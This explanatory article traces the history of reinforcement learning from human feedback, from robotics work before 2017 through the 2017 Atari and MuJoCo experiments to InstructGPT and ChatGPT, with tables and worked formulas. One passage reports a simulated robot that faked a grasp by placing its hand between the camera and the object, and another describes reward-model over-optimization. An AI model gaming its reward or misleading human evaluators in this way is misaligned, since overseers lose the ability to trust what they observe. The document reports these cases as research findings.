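# From comparing clips of games and robots to RLHF in InstructGPT and ChatGPT

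## The terms and the sequence of projects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two or more samples of that behaviour and pick the best. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score that the system is then trained to raise. In 2017 researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train game players and simulated robots, with people comparing video clips a second or two long. OpenAI adapted the method to written language from 2019 onwards, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and ChatGPT.

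### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a score. The program is called an agent. In Pong, one of the Atari games in the 2017 experiments, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent moves the green paddle on the right. At each time step it receives an observation, which in Pong is the last few frames of the screen, and takes an action: paddle up, paddle down or no move. The network that picks the action is the policy. The game also returns a number, the reward, which is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the green paddle and 0 at almost every other step. An episode is one run of play from start to finish. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call the full sequence of observations and actions in an episode a trajectory. A clip is a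 one- to two-second piece of a trajectory, short enough for a person to watch and judge in a few seconds.

Training usually begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. An algorithm runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Reward here means the sum of all later rewards, not just the next one, because the stroke that wins a point in Pong comes well before the point. Most methods discount distant rewards, maximising r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a γ of 0.99 for Atari, so a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 37 percent of a point scored at once. The text projects all used one such algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which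 John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO limits how far any single update moves the policy.

### Language models

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019, has 50,257 of them. For any run of tokens the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, define the model by the probability it gives to a whole text, which is the product of those single steps:

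p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write with such a model, a computer draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. No one tells the network which texts are good at this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers, called demonstrations, and the model trains to imitate them. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the response is everything the model produces in reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives "List five ideas for how to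 regain enthusiasm for my career" as a typical prompt, to which the response would be the list.

The reinforcement learning terms used for games carry over easily to text, though text has no built-in score like Pong's. The language model is the policy, the observation is the prompt plus any tokens the model has already produced, the action is the next token, and each response is one episode. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave a single, undiscounted reward for each finished summary.

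### Behaviour that people can recognise but not specify

Most tasks outside games lack a scoreboard too. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that formula. A rough version is easy to write, but training then maximises the rough version, sometimes through behaviour that nobody wanted. People can demonstrate a task that they can do themselves, but demonstration does not help with a machine that has many joints and does not resemble a human body. A person watching that machine can still tell at once whether it is doing well. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

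Text fits this description less well, because people can write a summary, and in these projects they wrote thousands of example answers. The lack of a formula is still a problem. Stiennon and colleagues cite criticism that ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, correlates poorly with human judgement. Their objection to demonstrations is that a model trained to imitate human text gets no signal that inventing a fact is a worse error than choosing the wrong synonym, and it also learns from the bad examples in its data. The argument for comparisons in text therefore starts mostly from the limits of imitation, rather than from behaviour that people cannot show, as it did for robots.

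People could in principle hand out the reward themselves, step by step. But the agents of 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can sit through that. The answer common to all the projects has three parts:

1. Collect comparisons. A labeler, someone paid to compare outputs or to write example answers, sees two or more clips or responses and marks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a network (the 2017 paper has "reward predictor") that takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a number, and its training pushes the number up for whatever labelers preferred.
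3. Train a policy on it. Reinforcement learning proceeds as it would in Pong, with the reward model's output in place of the game's points.

Using a reward model makes the scheme practical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes that the policy can keep training on behaviour that no person has judged, and that researchers can test the reward model separately from the policy. Using one also means assuming that people's choices can be treated as if a single number lay behind them. A preference is a choice between things, while a reward is a quantity attached to one thing, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) stresses that the two differ in kind.

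Because the reward model is only an estimate from limited data, a policy can raise its score while people come to like the results less, a failure called over-optimization. A common safeguard in the text projects is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Fresh judgements also help, and labelers can provide them while the policy trains (online collection) or in large rounds between training runs (batch collection). The usual measure of success for text is the win rate, which is how often people prefer one model's responses to those of a specified rival.

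### The projects from 2017 to 2022

Two of the projects concern games and robots, and the other six concern text. Ibarz and colleagues used only Atari games and added human demonstrations to the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues moved to language, where a score is hardest to find, with two tasks: continuing a passage in a given style and summarizing. Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit. In 2021 OpenAI extended the method in two directions. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, summarized whole novels, which take a labeler more than 12 hours on average to read, by having the model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to answer questions using a text-only web browser and to give its references. InstructGPT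 widened the task to almost anything customers typed into OpenAI's web interface. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the model as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with slight differences in data collection.

| Date | Authors | What people compared | Size of model (parameters) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of 1–2 second clips of Atari games and simulated robots | Reward models of a few small layers | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
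| November 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues | Pairs of 1.7-second clips of Atari games | Convolutional reward model for game images | Up to 6,800 per run, mostly simulated |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Four continuations or summaries, best one chosen | 774 million | 5,000 (style), 60,000 (summaries) |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 |
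| September 2021 | Wu and colleagues | Pairs of summaries of parts of books | 6 and 175 billion | About 100,000, demonstrations included |
| December 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | Pairs of answers with references | 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | About 21,500 |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Several responses to one prompt, ranked | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
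| November 2022 | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Responses in a conversation | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The figures in the last column use different units. Those for 2017 are per task, because each game and each robot task had its own reward model. Over seven games and eight robot tasks they add up to about 44,000, which is comparable to the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues gathered for one task. In most of the 2018 runs, a program with access to the true game score gave the answers instead of a person. Choosing the best of four, as in 2019, gives three comparisons, and fully ranking four responses gives six, so the InstructGPT labelers produced several times more comparisons than the number of prompts suggests. WebGPT used about 16,000 of its comparisons to train the reward models and the remaining 5,500 only for evaluation.

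The growth in size is much clearer. The layer sizes that Christiano and colleagues list imply reward models of at most a few hundred thousand parameters, while the largest text models have 175 billion.

No one is an author of all seven papers, but each paper shares at least two authors with the one before it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, is on five of them, including InstructGPT. Jeff Wu is on all five of the text papers, and Long Ouyang is on the last four. Jan Leike worked on the two Atari papers at DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI, where he helped manage the book project and was one of two team leads for InstructGPT. Dario Amodei is on the first four papers. Schulman, PPO's lead author, is on WebGPT and InstructGPT. Wu and colleagues also hired many of the labelers who had worked for Stiennon and colleagues.

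OpenAI's post on the 2020 project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, presents the approach as a direct continuation of the company's earlier work on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure from the 2019 and 2020 papers and traced the technique back to the work on simulated robots and Atari games.

### Where the name came from

The method is several years older than its name. Christiano and colleagues put "human preferences" in their title and used the phrase "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" to describe other people's earlier experiments. Ziegler and colleagues wrote of "reward learning", Stiennon and colleagues wrote of training with "human feedback", and the phrase in OpenAI's post was "RL fine-tuning with human feedback". In September 2021, Wu and colleagues were still using "reinforcement learning (RL) from human preferences".

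The abbreviation appears three months later, in a paper from Anthropic, another AI company. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and cited the 2017 paper for it. Amodei and Tom Brown, who were by then at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. The phrase comes up in passing and isn't presented as new, so it may well have been in spoken use before then. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used both the full name and the abbreviation. Askell co-wrote that paper too, having worked on InstructGPT while at OpenAI. A month later the full name was in a title, when Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In November OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT introduced the term to the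 general public.

Kaufmann and colleagues similarly describe RLHF as a term that arose as an alternative to the older "preference-based reinforcement learning". They add that Christiano and colleagues used the older term, which is not quite right, because it appears in the 2017 paper only in the titles of works in the bibliography. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the newer term to the 2017 paper, treating its Atari experiments as the work that introduced RLHF. The term has also broadened. Kaufmann and colleagues count numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language as human feedback, whereas the reward models in the table above all learned from comparisons.

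## Learning from human judgements in robotics before 2017

By 2017, researchers had been training programs on people's judgements for about a decade, mostly on small control problems. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and they name two groups, one in Paris and one in Oregon, whose methods they follow closely.

### Approval signals

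The simplest way to teach a program by judgement is to tell it, move by move, whether it did well. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, tried this on Tetris, the game in which falling blocks have to fill complete rows. (The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.) After each block landed, a trainer could send a positive or negative signal. The program described the placement by how it changed 22 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes, and predicted the trainer's signal as a weighted sum of those changes. It then corrected each weight by

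wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (signal − prediction) × Δfᵢ

where Δfᵢ is the change in feature i and α sets the size of the step. For the next block it computed the prediction for every legal placement and chose the highest.

The program had a model of human approval, but it did no reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it never added up later rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who dislikes a placement has already considered its consequences. This made learning fast. Nine trainers, four of them with no background in computer science, got the program to clear about 66 lines a game by the third game. The fastest self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage and needed 120 games to reach 50. But a genetic algorithm eventually did far better, averaging 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, while most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because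 they thought they could not improve the program further.

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) reported results for their method, TAMER, on two tasks, again with lay trainers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER, like their own method, learns a reward function, but point out that it was tested on tasks where a good policy can be learned quickly. Knox and Stone also recognised that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so a move praised in the first game may not be praised in the third. This affects comparisons less, since the person judges both items at about the same time.

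### Ranking whole runs

Another argument for comparisons is that numerical feedback is often arbitrary. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) observes that in many real domains it is missing, or designers make it up to suit the algorithm. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) repeats the usual example, which comes from medicine. A designer training a treatment policy has to put a number on the patient's death. Any number is fairly arbitrary, and the designer can only find out how it affects the policy by trial and error.

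Fürnkranz and colleagues formalized the problem using preferences between pairs of trajectories, without numerical scores. Their algorithm applies this framework to single decisions. In a given state, it tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end of the episode, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. The policy then learns to rank actions in the same way in other states.

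The Paris group ranked complete runs instead. It was working on swarm robotics, where a designer knows what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for the single robot nor demonstrate its part. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, proposed a loop of four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the run against earlier ones, a program fits a score to the rankings, and the robot searches on its own for a policy with a higher score. The score is a weighted sum,

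J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the share of the run that the robot spent in situation i. A clustering algorithm finds the situations by grouping similar sensor and motor readings. The program picks the smallest weights that put each better-ranked run at least one point above the worse one, with a penalty where the rankings make this impossible. For the search, the robot makes random variations of its best policy and adds a bonus for behaviour unlike anything it has shown before.

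Akrour and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors, which had to cross a maze. It reached the far end after an average of 39 demonstrations. A version without the learned score, which showed the expert every candidate policy, needed 140. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. This is early evidence that a fitted model can replace most of the expert's judgements, which is the main source of efficiency in RLHF. However, the experiments used a rule instead of a human expert. In the maze, the rule preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner.

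The next paper dealt with which run to show. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered all the weightings w that agree with the rankings so far. For a candidate run u and the best run to date u*, they defined the expected utility of selection as

EUS(u) = E[max(w·u, w·u*)]

where w·u is the weighted sum above and the average E runs over those weightings. A run scores well if it is likely to be good, or if some plausible weightings rate it far above the current best. Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so APRIL uses just two weightings, one for each answer the expert might give.

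Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. One task was to set drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months. The other was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in two rounds on the first task and about seven on the second, and APRIL matched it after 15 rankings on both. This is a good result for APRIL because inverse reinforcement learning started with a complete expert solution, while APRIL received one bit per run, indicating whether the run was better than the previous best.

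The 2014 paper modelled a user who sometimes makes mistakes. The user always answers correctly if the true difference z between two runs is larger than some threshold δ. For smaller differences, the chance of preferring the first run is (δ + z)/2δ, which is one half when the runs are equally good. Akrour and colleagues varied both how error-prone the simulated user was and the error-proneness assumed in the program. Overestimating it led the user to make more mistakes, because the program learned slowly and kept showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. The group also trained Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 interactions when the problem had 13 possible states and 24 interactions when it had 20.

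### Short runs and numerical ratings

Judging a whole run takes time. A person may also like one part of a run and dislike another, as Akrour and colleagues had pointed out in 2011. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of the Oregon group instead showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. On most tasks a run lasted 10 or 20 time steps. For balancing a bicycle it lasted 300 steps, a few seconds of riding, out of a full task of 30,000.

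"A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries" (2012) learns a policy from an expert's comparisons of pairs of runs, without a reward model. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like what that policy would have done, with some random error when the two are about equally close. The program keeps many candidate target policies, sampled according to how well they explain the answers so far. To choose a question, it draws two candidates, runs both from the same state, and asks the expert only if the runs differ enough. A slower method picks the question whose answer is expected to change the distribution over candidates most. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked nearly identical. On the bicycle task, choosing questions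 carefully instead of at random made little difference.

Wilson and colleagues criticised a 2011 version of the action-ranking method for relying on a known reward function and never asking an expert. Their own expert was also a program, one that compared each run with a hand-designed target policy. Their method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and some prior knowledge of which states are worth asking about. Akrour and colleagues objected to the need for this prior knowledge in 2014, but conceded that their own long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely.

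While other researchers were moving towards comparisons, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used numerical ratings to teach a robot arm to grasp. They accepted that people are better at relative than at absolute judgements, but objected that ranking an attempt against the previous best yields only one bit of information. In psychological experiments, people judging a single quality could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to tell apart roughly 3 to 15 levels. Since ratings are noisy, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The robot requested a rating only when that uncertainty was large relative to the noise in the ratings. It could also use the reward function it learned while grasping a box to learn to grasp a pestle.

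Christiano and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking questions where the model is unsure, and cite this group for it, but they kept comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. It also matters less that each comparison carries little information if a person can make one every few seconds.

### The statistics of paired comparison

The method of turning choices into scores is much older than this work. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking items that people have compared only in pairs. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. An item of strength 2 should therefore beat an item of strength 1 two times in three. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Not every pair has to be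 compared, because results against common opponents link the items.

Christiano and colleagues explain their 2017 method by comparing it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the difference between two clips' predicted rewards likewise predicts how often a person prefers one of them. Unlike the Elo system, which rates players only after they have played some games, a reward model can also rate clips that nobody has compared.

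### The limits that the 2017 paper named

Christiano and colleagues explain their changes by the limits they saw in these two groups' methods.

| Earlier limit | Where | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or target policy is a linear function of hand-coded features | Akrour and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues | A neural network computes the reward, from screen images in the case of Atari |
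| Continuous tasks have four degrees of freedom | Akrour and colleagues | Deep reinforcement learning handles robots with dozens, and Atari games |
| The expert judges whole runs | Akrour and colleagues | People judge clips of one to two seconds |
| Both runs start from the same chosen state | Wilson and colleagues | Clips come from ordinary training runs and usually start in different states |
| A program gives the answers | Wilson and colleagues | Paid contractors answer, after reading one or two sentences about the task |

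The first row is a little unfair to the Paris group, whose 2011 and 2012 papers got their features by automatically clustering the robot's own readings so that nobody had to design them. Those papers did assume that the score was linear in the features, a limit that a deep network removed. The last row could also include the maze, cancer and mountain car experiments, where a program gave the answers too. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues still used simulated answers for most of their runs, and a co-author supplied the human answers for two of the eight robot tasks.

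Judging clips instead of whole runs greatly reduced the human time needed per judgement. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times the human time, so each judgement must have taken less than a tenth as long. In the bicycle task, for example, a complete ride of 30,000 steps lasts five minutes if 300 steps last about three seconds. Akrour and colleagues needed 15 rankings for this task in 2014, and watching 15 complete rides would have taken a person at most an hour and a quarter. In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds per pair of clips and made 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game in about five hours, which is about 370 times as many judgements in four times the viewing time.

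Clips can be only so short, because people need time to understand any scene. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to clip length. With shorter clips, people spend most of their time working out what is happening.

### Who deserves the credit

Researchers were fitting models to human judgements years before the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, although press articles and interviews still often say that OpenAI invented RLHF. Knox and Stone fitted a model to human approval in 2008. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues fitted a score to rankings and searched for policies that raised it, and by 2012 Wilson and colleagues were asking about pairs of short runs. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have invented the method. They write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as that of Akrour's group, and that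 their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to behaviour far more complex than anyone had taught this way before. It also stresses that the people giving feedback were not experts, which was new for learning from comparisons, although TAMER had already relied on lay trainers. OpenAI and DeepMind turned an existing method into one that worked on hard problems, and OpenAI then adapted it to language models.

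Lambert and colleagues trace the method back much further, to largely unrelated fields. The idea that preferences can be measured comes from philosophy and economics. They follow it from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told readers to weigh a good or an evil by its probability as well as its size, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's work of 1931. The word "reward" comes from psychologists' experiments on animal learning. The mathematics comes from control theory, especially Richard Bellman's equation of 1957, which defines the value of a state as the reward available there plus the discounted value of the states that follow.

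Lambert and colleagues see a risk in RLHF's use of optimisation methods from control theory without the conditions that had justified them. Control engineers usually worked with objectives that have a definite best solution, such as making a movement with the least energy, while a model of human preferences has no such optimum. Some economists doubt that anyone can measure preferences, since people also have preferences about what they and others prefer. Lambert and colleagues add that writing on RLHF seldom mentions the closely related field of inverse reinforcement learning. One exception is the 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues in Paris, which describes their method as a variant of inverse optimal control, the engineering name for inverse reinforcement learning.

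## The 2017 procedure: comparing clips of games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, in separate processes that did not wait for one another. The policy therefore trained on a reward that kept changing, and people kept judging new behaviour as the policy improved.

### Training the policy

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle train the agent using the reward model's outputs. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, because these had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

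"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games. A2C trains a policy and a critic, a network output that estimates how much reward is still to come. It makes an action more likely if the action turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel, and the policy updates after every five steps. A full run lasts 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second.

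Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which caps how far one update can move the policy's action probabilities. They used settings from ordinary reinforcement learning for nearly everything except a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. TRPO's cap normally keeps a policy trying different things, but they found that this may not be enough when the reward changes during training.

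### Choosing clips and collecting answers

A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds and an Atari clip 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The labeler sees two clips side by side and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards any pair marked "can't tell". Labeling took about 30 minutes for the quickest tasks and five hours for an Atari game. For a game, labelers saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the agent's run.

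Labelers received written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, followed by a short guide for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to favor movement of the body to the right and use height to decide between clips that were about equal on that. Labelers for the games also had to play the game for five minutes first, because it is often unclear from short clips what a game is about.

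These guides come close to stating the true reward in words. The one for Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a red dot, even ranks a clip where the arm stays at a medium distance throughout above one where it is near for part of the time and far for the rest. The benchmarks therefore mostly test whether comparisons can convey a goal that somebody can already describe, and their results are weaker evidence about goals that people can only recognise.

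Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models to decide which pairs of clips to show the labeler. The system draws clips from the agent's latest behaviour to make ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and each model predicts which clip in a pair a person would prefer. The labeler gets the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, if the three models put the chance of a preference for the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for another, the system shows the first pair, because the labeler's answer will correct at least one of the models.

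People compare clips most often at the start of training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons show clips from an untrained policy that moves at random. On Atari, the first 500 do, and the reward model trains on them before the policy starts learning. This reduces the risk that an untrained reward model steers the policy into a bad habit it cannot get out of. The rate of comparisons on Atari then falls to about half after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new situations carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it no longer uses the oldest 2,500.

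### Fitting the reward model

The reward model gives a number to every step, while people judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connect the two by adding up the numbers over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison, with exp(R) as the strength of a clip. For example, if two clips have three steps each, and the reward model gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the steps of clip 1 and 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0 to those of clip 2, the totals are 1 and 0. The formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), so the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 0.73.

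People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, choosing either clip with equal probability. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

Training then adjusts the network to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the person's choice. In the example the loss is 0.35 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.23 if the person picks clip 2. People don't mark which moment of a clip decided their choice, so the network has to infer it from many clips. Steps that often appear in preferred clips end up with high numbers.

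The 10 percent allowance matters most for clear cases. It keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on one answer cannot exceed 3.0. Without it, if the totals differ by 10 and the labeler presses the wrong key, the loss is 10, and training changes the network's parameters substantially to fit the mistake. With the allowance, the same answer pushes the two totals together less than a thousandth as hard.

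The formula weights all steps equally, which assumes that people do not care when in the clip something good happens. It also depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to every step in the example would give totals of 16 and 15 and the same probability of 0.73. Because the comparisons cannot determine the general level of the reward, Christiano and colleagues shift the predictions to an average of zero and rescale them to a constant spread before using them to train the policy.

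The reward networks are simple. For robots, the network has two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it processes the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, with four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. Each member of the ensemble trains on its own random draw from the stored comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of the three outputs. About 37 percent of the comparisons are held out of each member's training to check for overfitting. If the loss on these rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the network is memorising answers, and the system strengthens a penalty on large weights. If the loss falls below 1.1 times the training loss, the system relaxes the penalty.

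### Hiding episode endings and scores

An environment can reveal information about the task even when it hides the reward. In the standard version of Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If the agent is receiving a small positive reward at each step, falling ends those rewards, so the agent learns to stay upright even if the reward model's outputs are unrelated to balance. In a test of learning from human answers, part of the agent's success would then come from the rule that ends the episode rather than from the answers.

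Christiano and colleagues removed these endings. A robot that fell over stayed in the episode. They added a penalty for falling to the true reward, which they used to measure results and simulate answers, and the agent had to learn about this penalty through comparisons. In the Atari games, the emulator still restarted after a lost game, but the agent got no signal that a life or a game had ended, so it experienced the whole run as one continuous episode. They also covered the on-screen score, the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro. On the robot tasks, they dropped the usual deduction for large joint forces from the true reward because a person watching a video cannot see forces.

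### Results on the robot tasks

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pendulum on a cart to walking on four legs. Christiano and colleagues trained one policy per task on 700 human answers. For comparison, they trained some policies on the true reward and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

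With 700 answers, training on the learned reward worked nearly as well as training on the true one on all eight tasks, although it was less stable. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than simulated ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues had not expected. Their explanation is that the learned reward also goes up for behaviour that usually comes before reward, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner. The conference version adds that differences in the scale of the reward or in the randomness bonus might also account for the improvement.

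On Ant, the four-legged robot, feedback from people worked clearly better than feedback from the program. This was partly because the instructions asked people to put standing upright ahead of speed, which turned out to be a good way to teach walking. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

### Results on Atari

The seven games were harder. The table compares policies trained on comparisons with policies trained on the game's own score.

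| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated answers match the game score or come close |
| Seaquest | Simulated answers get near the game score in the end, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Simulated answers get near it slowly; with human answers the agent never beats the first level |
| SpaceInvaders | Simulated answers never match the game score, though the agent often passes the first level |
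| Breakout | Simulated answers never match it; the agent reaches 20 points, or 50 with enough answers |
| Enduro | Human answers beat the game score |

On most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between labelers who shared a run, and uneven working hours, which bunched the answers around a few stages of the game. For Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour, they suspect that short clips are confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write more bluntly than the joint paper that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

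Enduro is a racing game that gives points for overtaking. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it gets almost no feedback from the score. Labelers tended to prefer any clip in which the car was gaining on the others, and the agent learned from those preferences. It outperformed an agent trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm, and its results were comparable to those of DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari learner. The Enduro result is the paper's best evidence that human judgement can provide useful feedback that a correct but sparse reward lacks. However, like every result in the paper that used human labelers, it comes from a single run, whereas the results with simulated labelers are averages over three runs for Atari and five for robots.

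### Behaviours without a score

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours for which no reward existed, comparing the clips themselves. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

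In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray report spending two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the work its joints do and its backward drift. By their account, the resulting backflips were much less elegant than those of the policy trained on comparisons. That policy needed less human time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience accumulated in the background. Nobody outside the project rated the results, so the only evidence for all three behaviours is the videos and the researchers' own opinion of them.

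The same post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The people comparing clips judged honestly, and the reward model fitted their comparisons, but they could not judge depth from one camera angle. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make distances visible, a fix that depends on someone noticing the false grasp.

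The preprint of the 2017 paper estimates the cost of an Atari run. A machine with 16 processor cores and one graphics card cost about $700 a month to rent, and training took about a day, so computing cost roughly $25 per run. Five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring little benefit, since computing already cost about as much as the labour. These figures exclude the researchers' time and failed runs.

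### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues ran ablation studies, removing parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used simulated answers throughout, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game.

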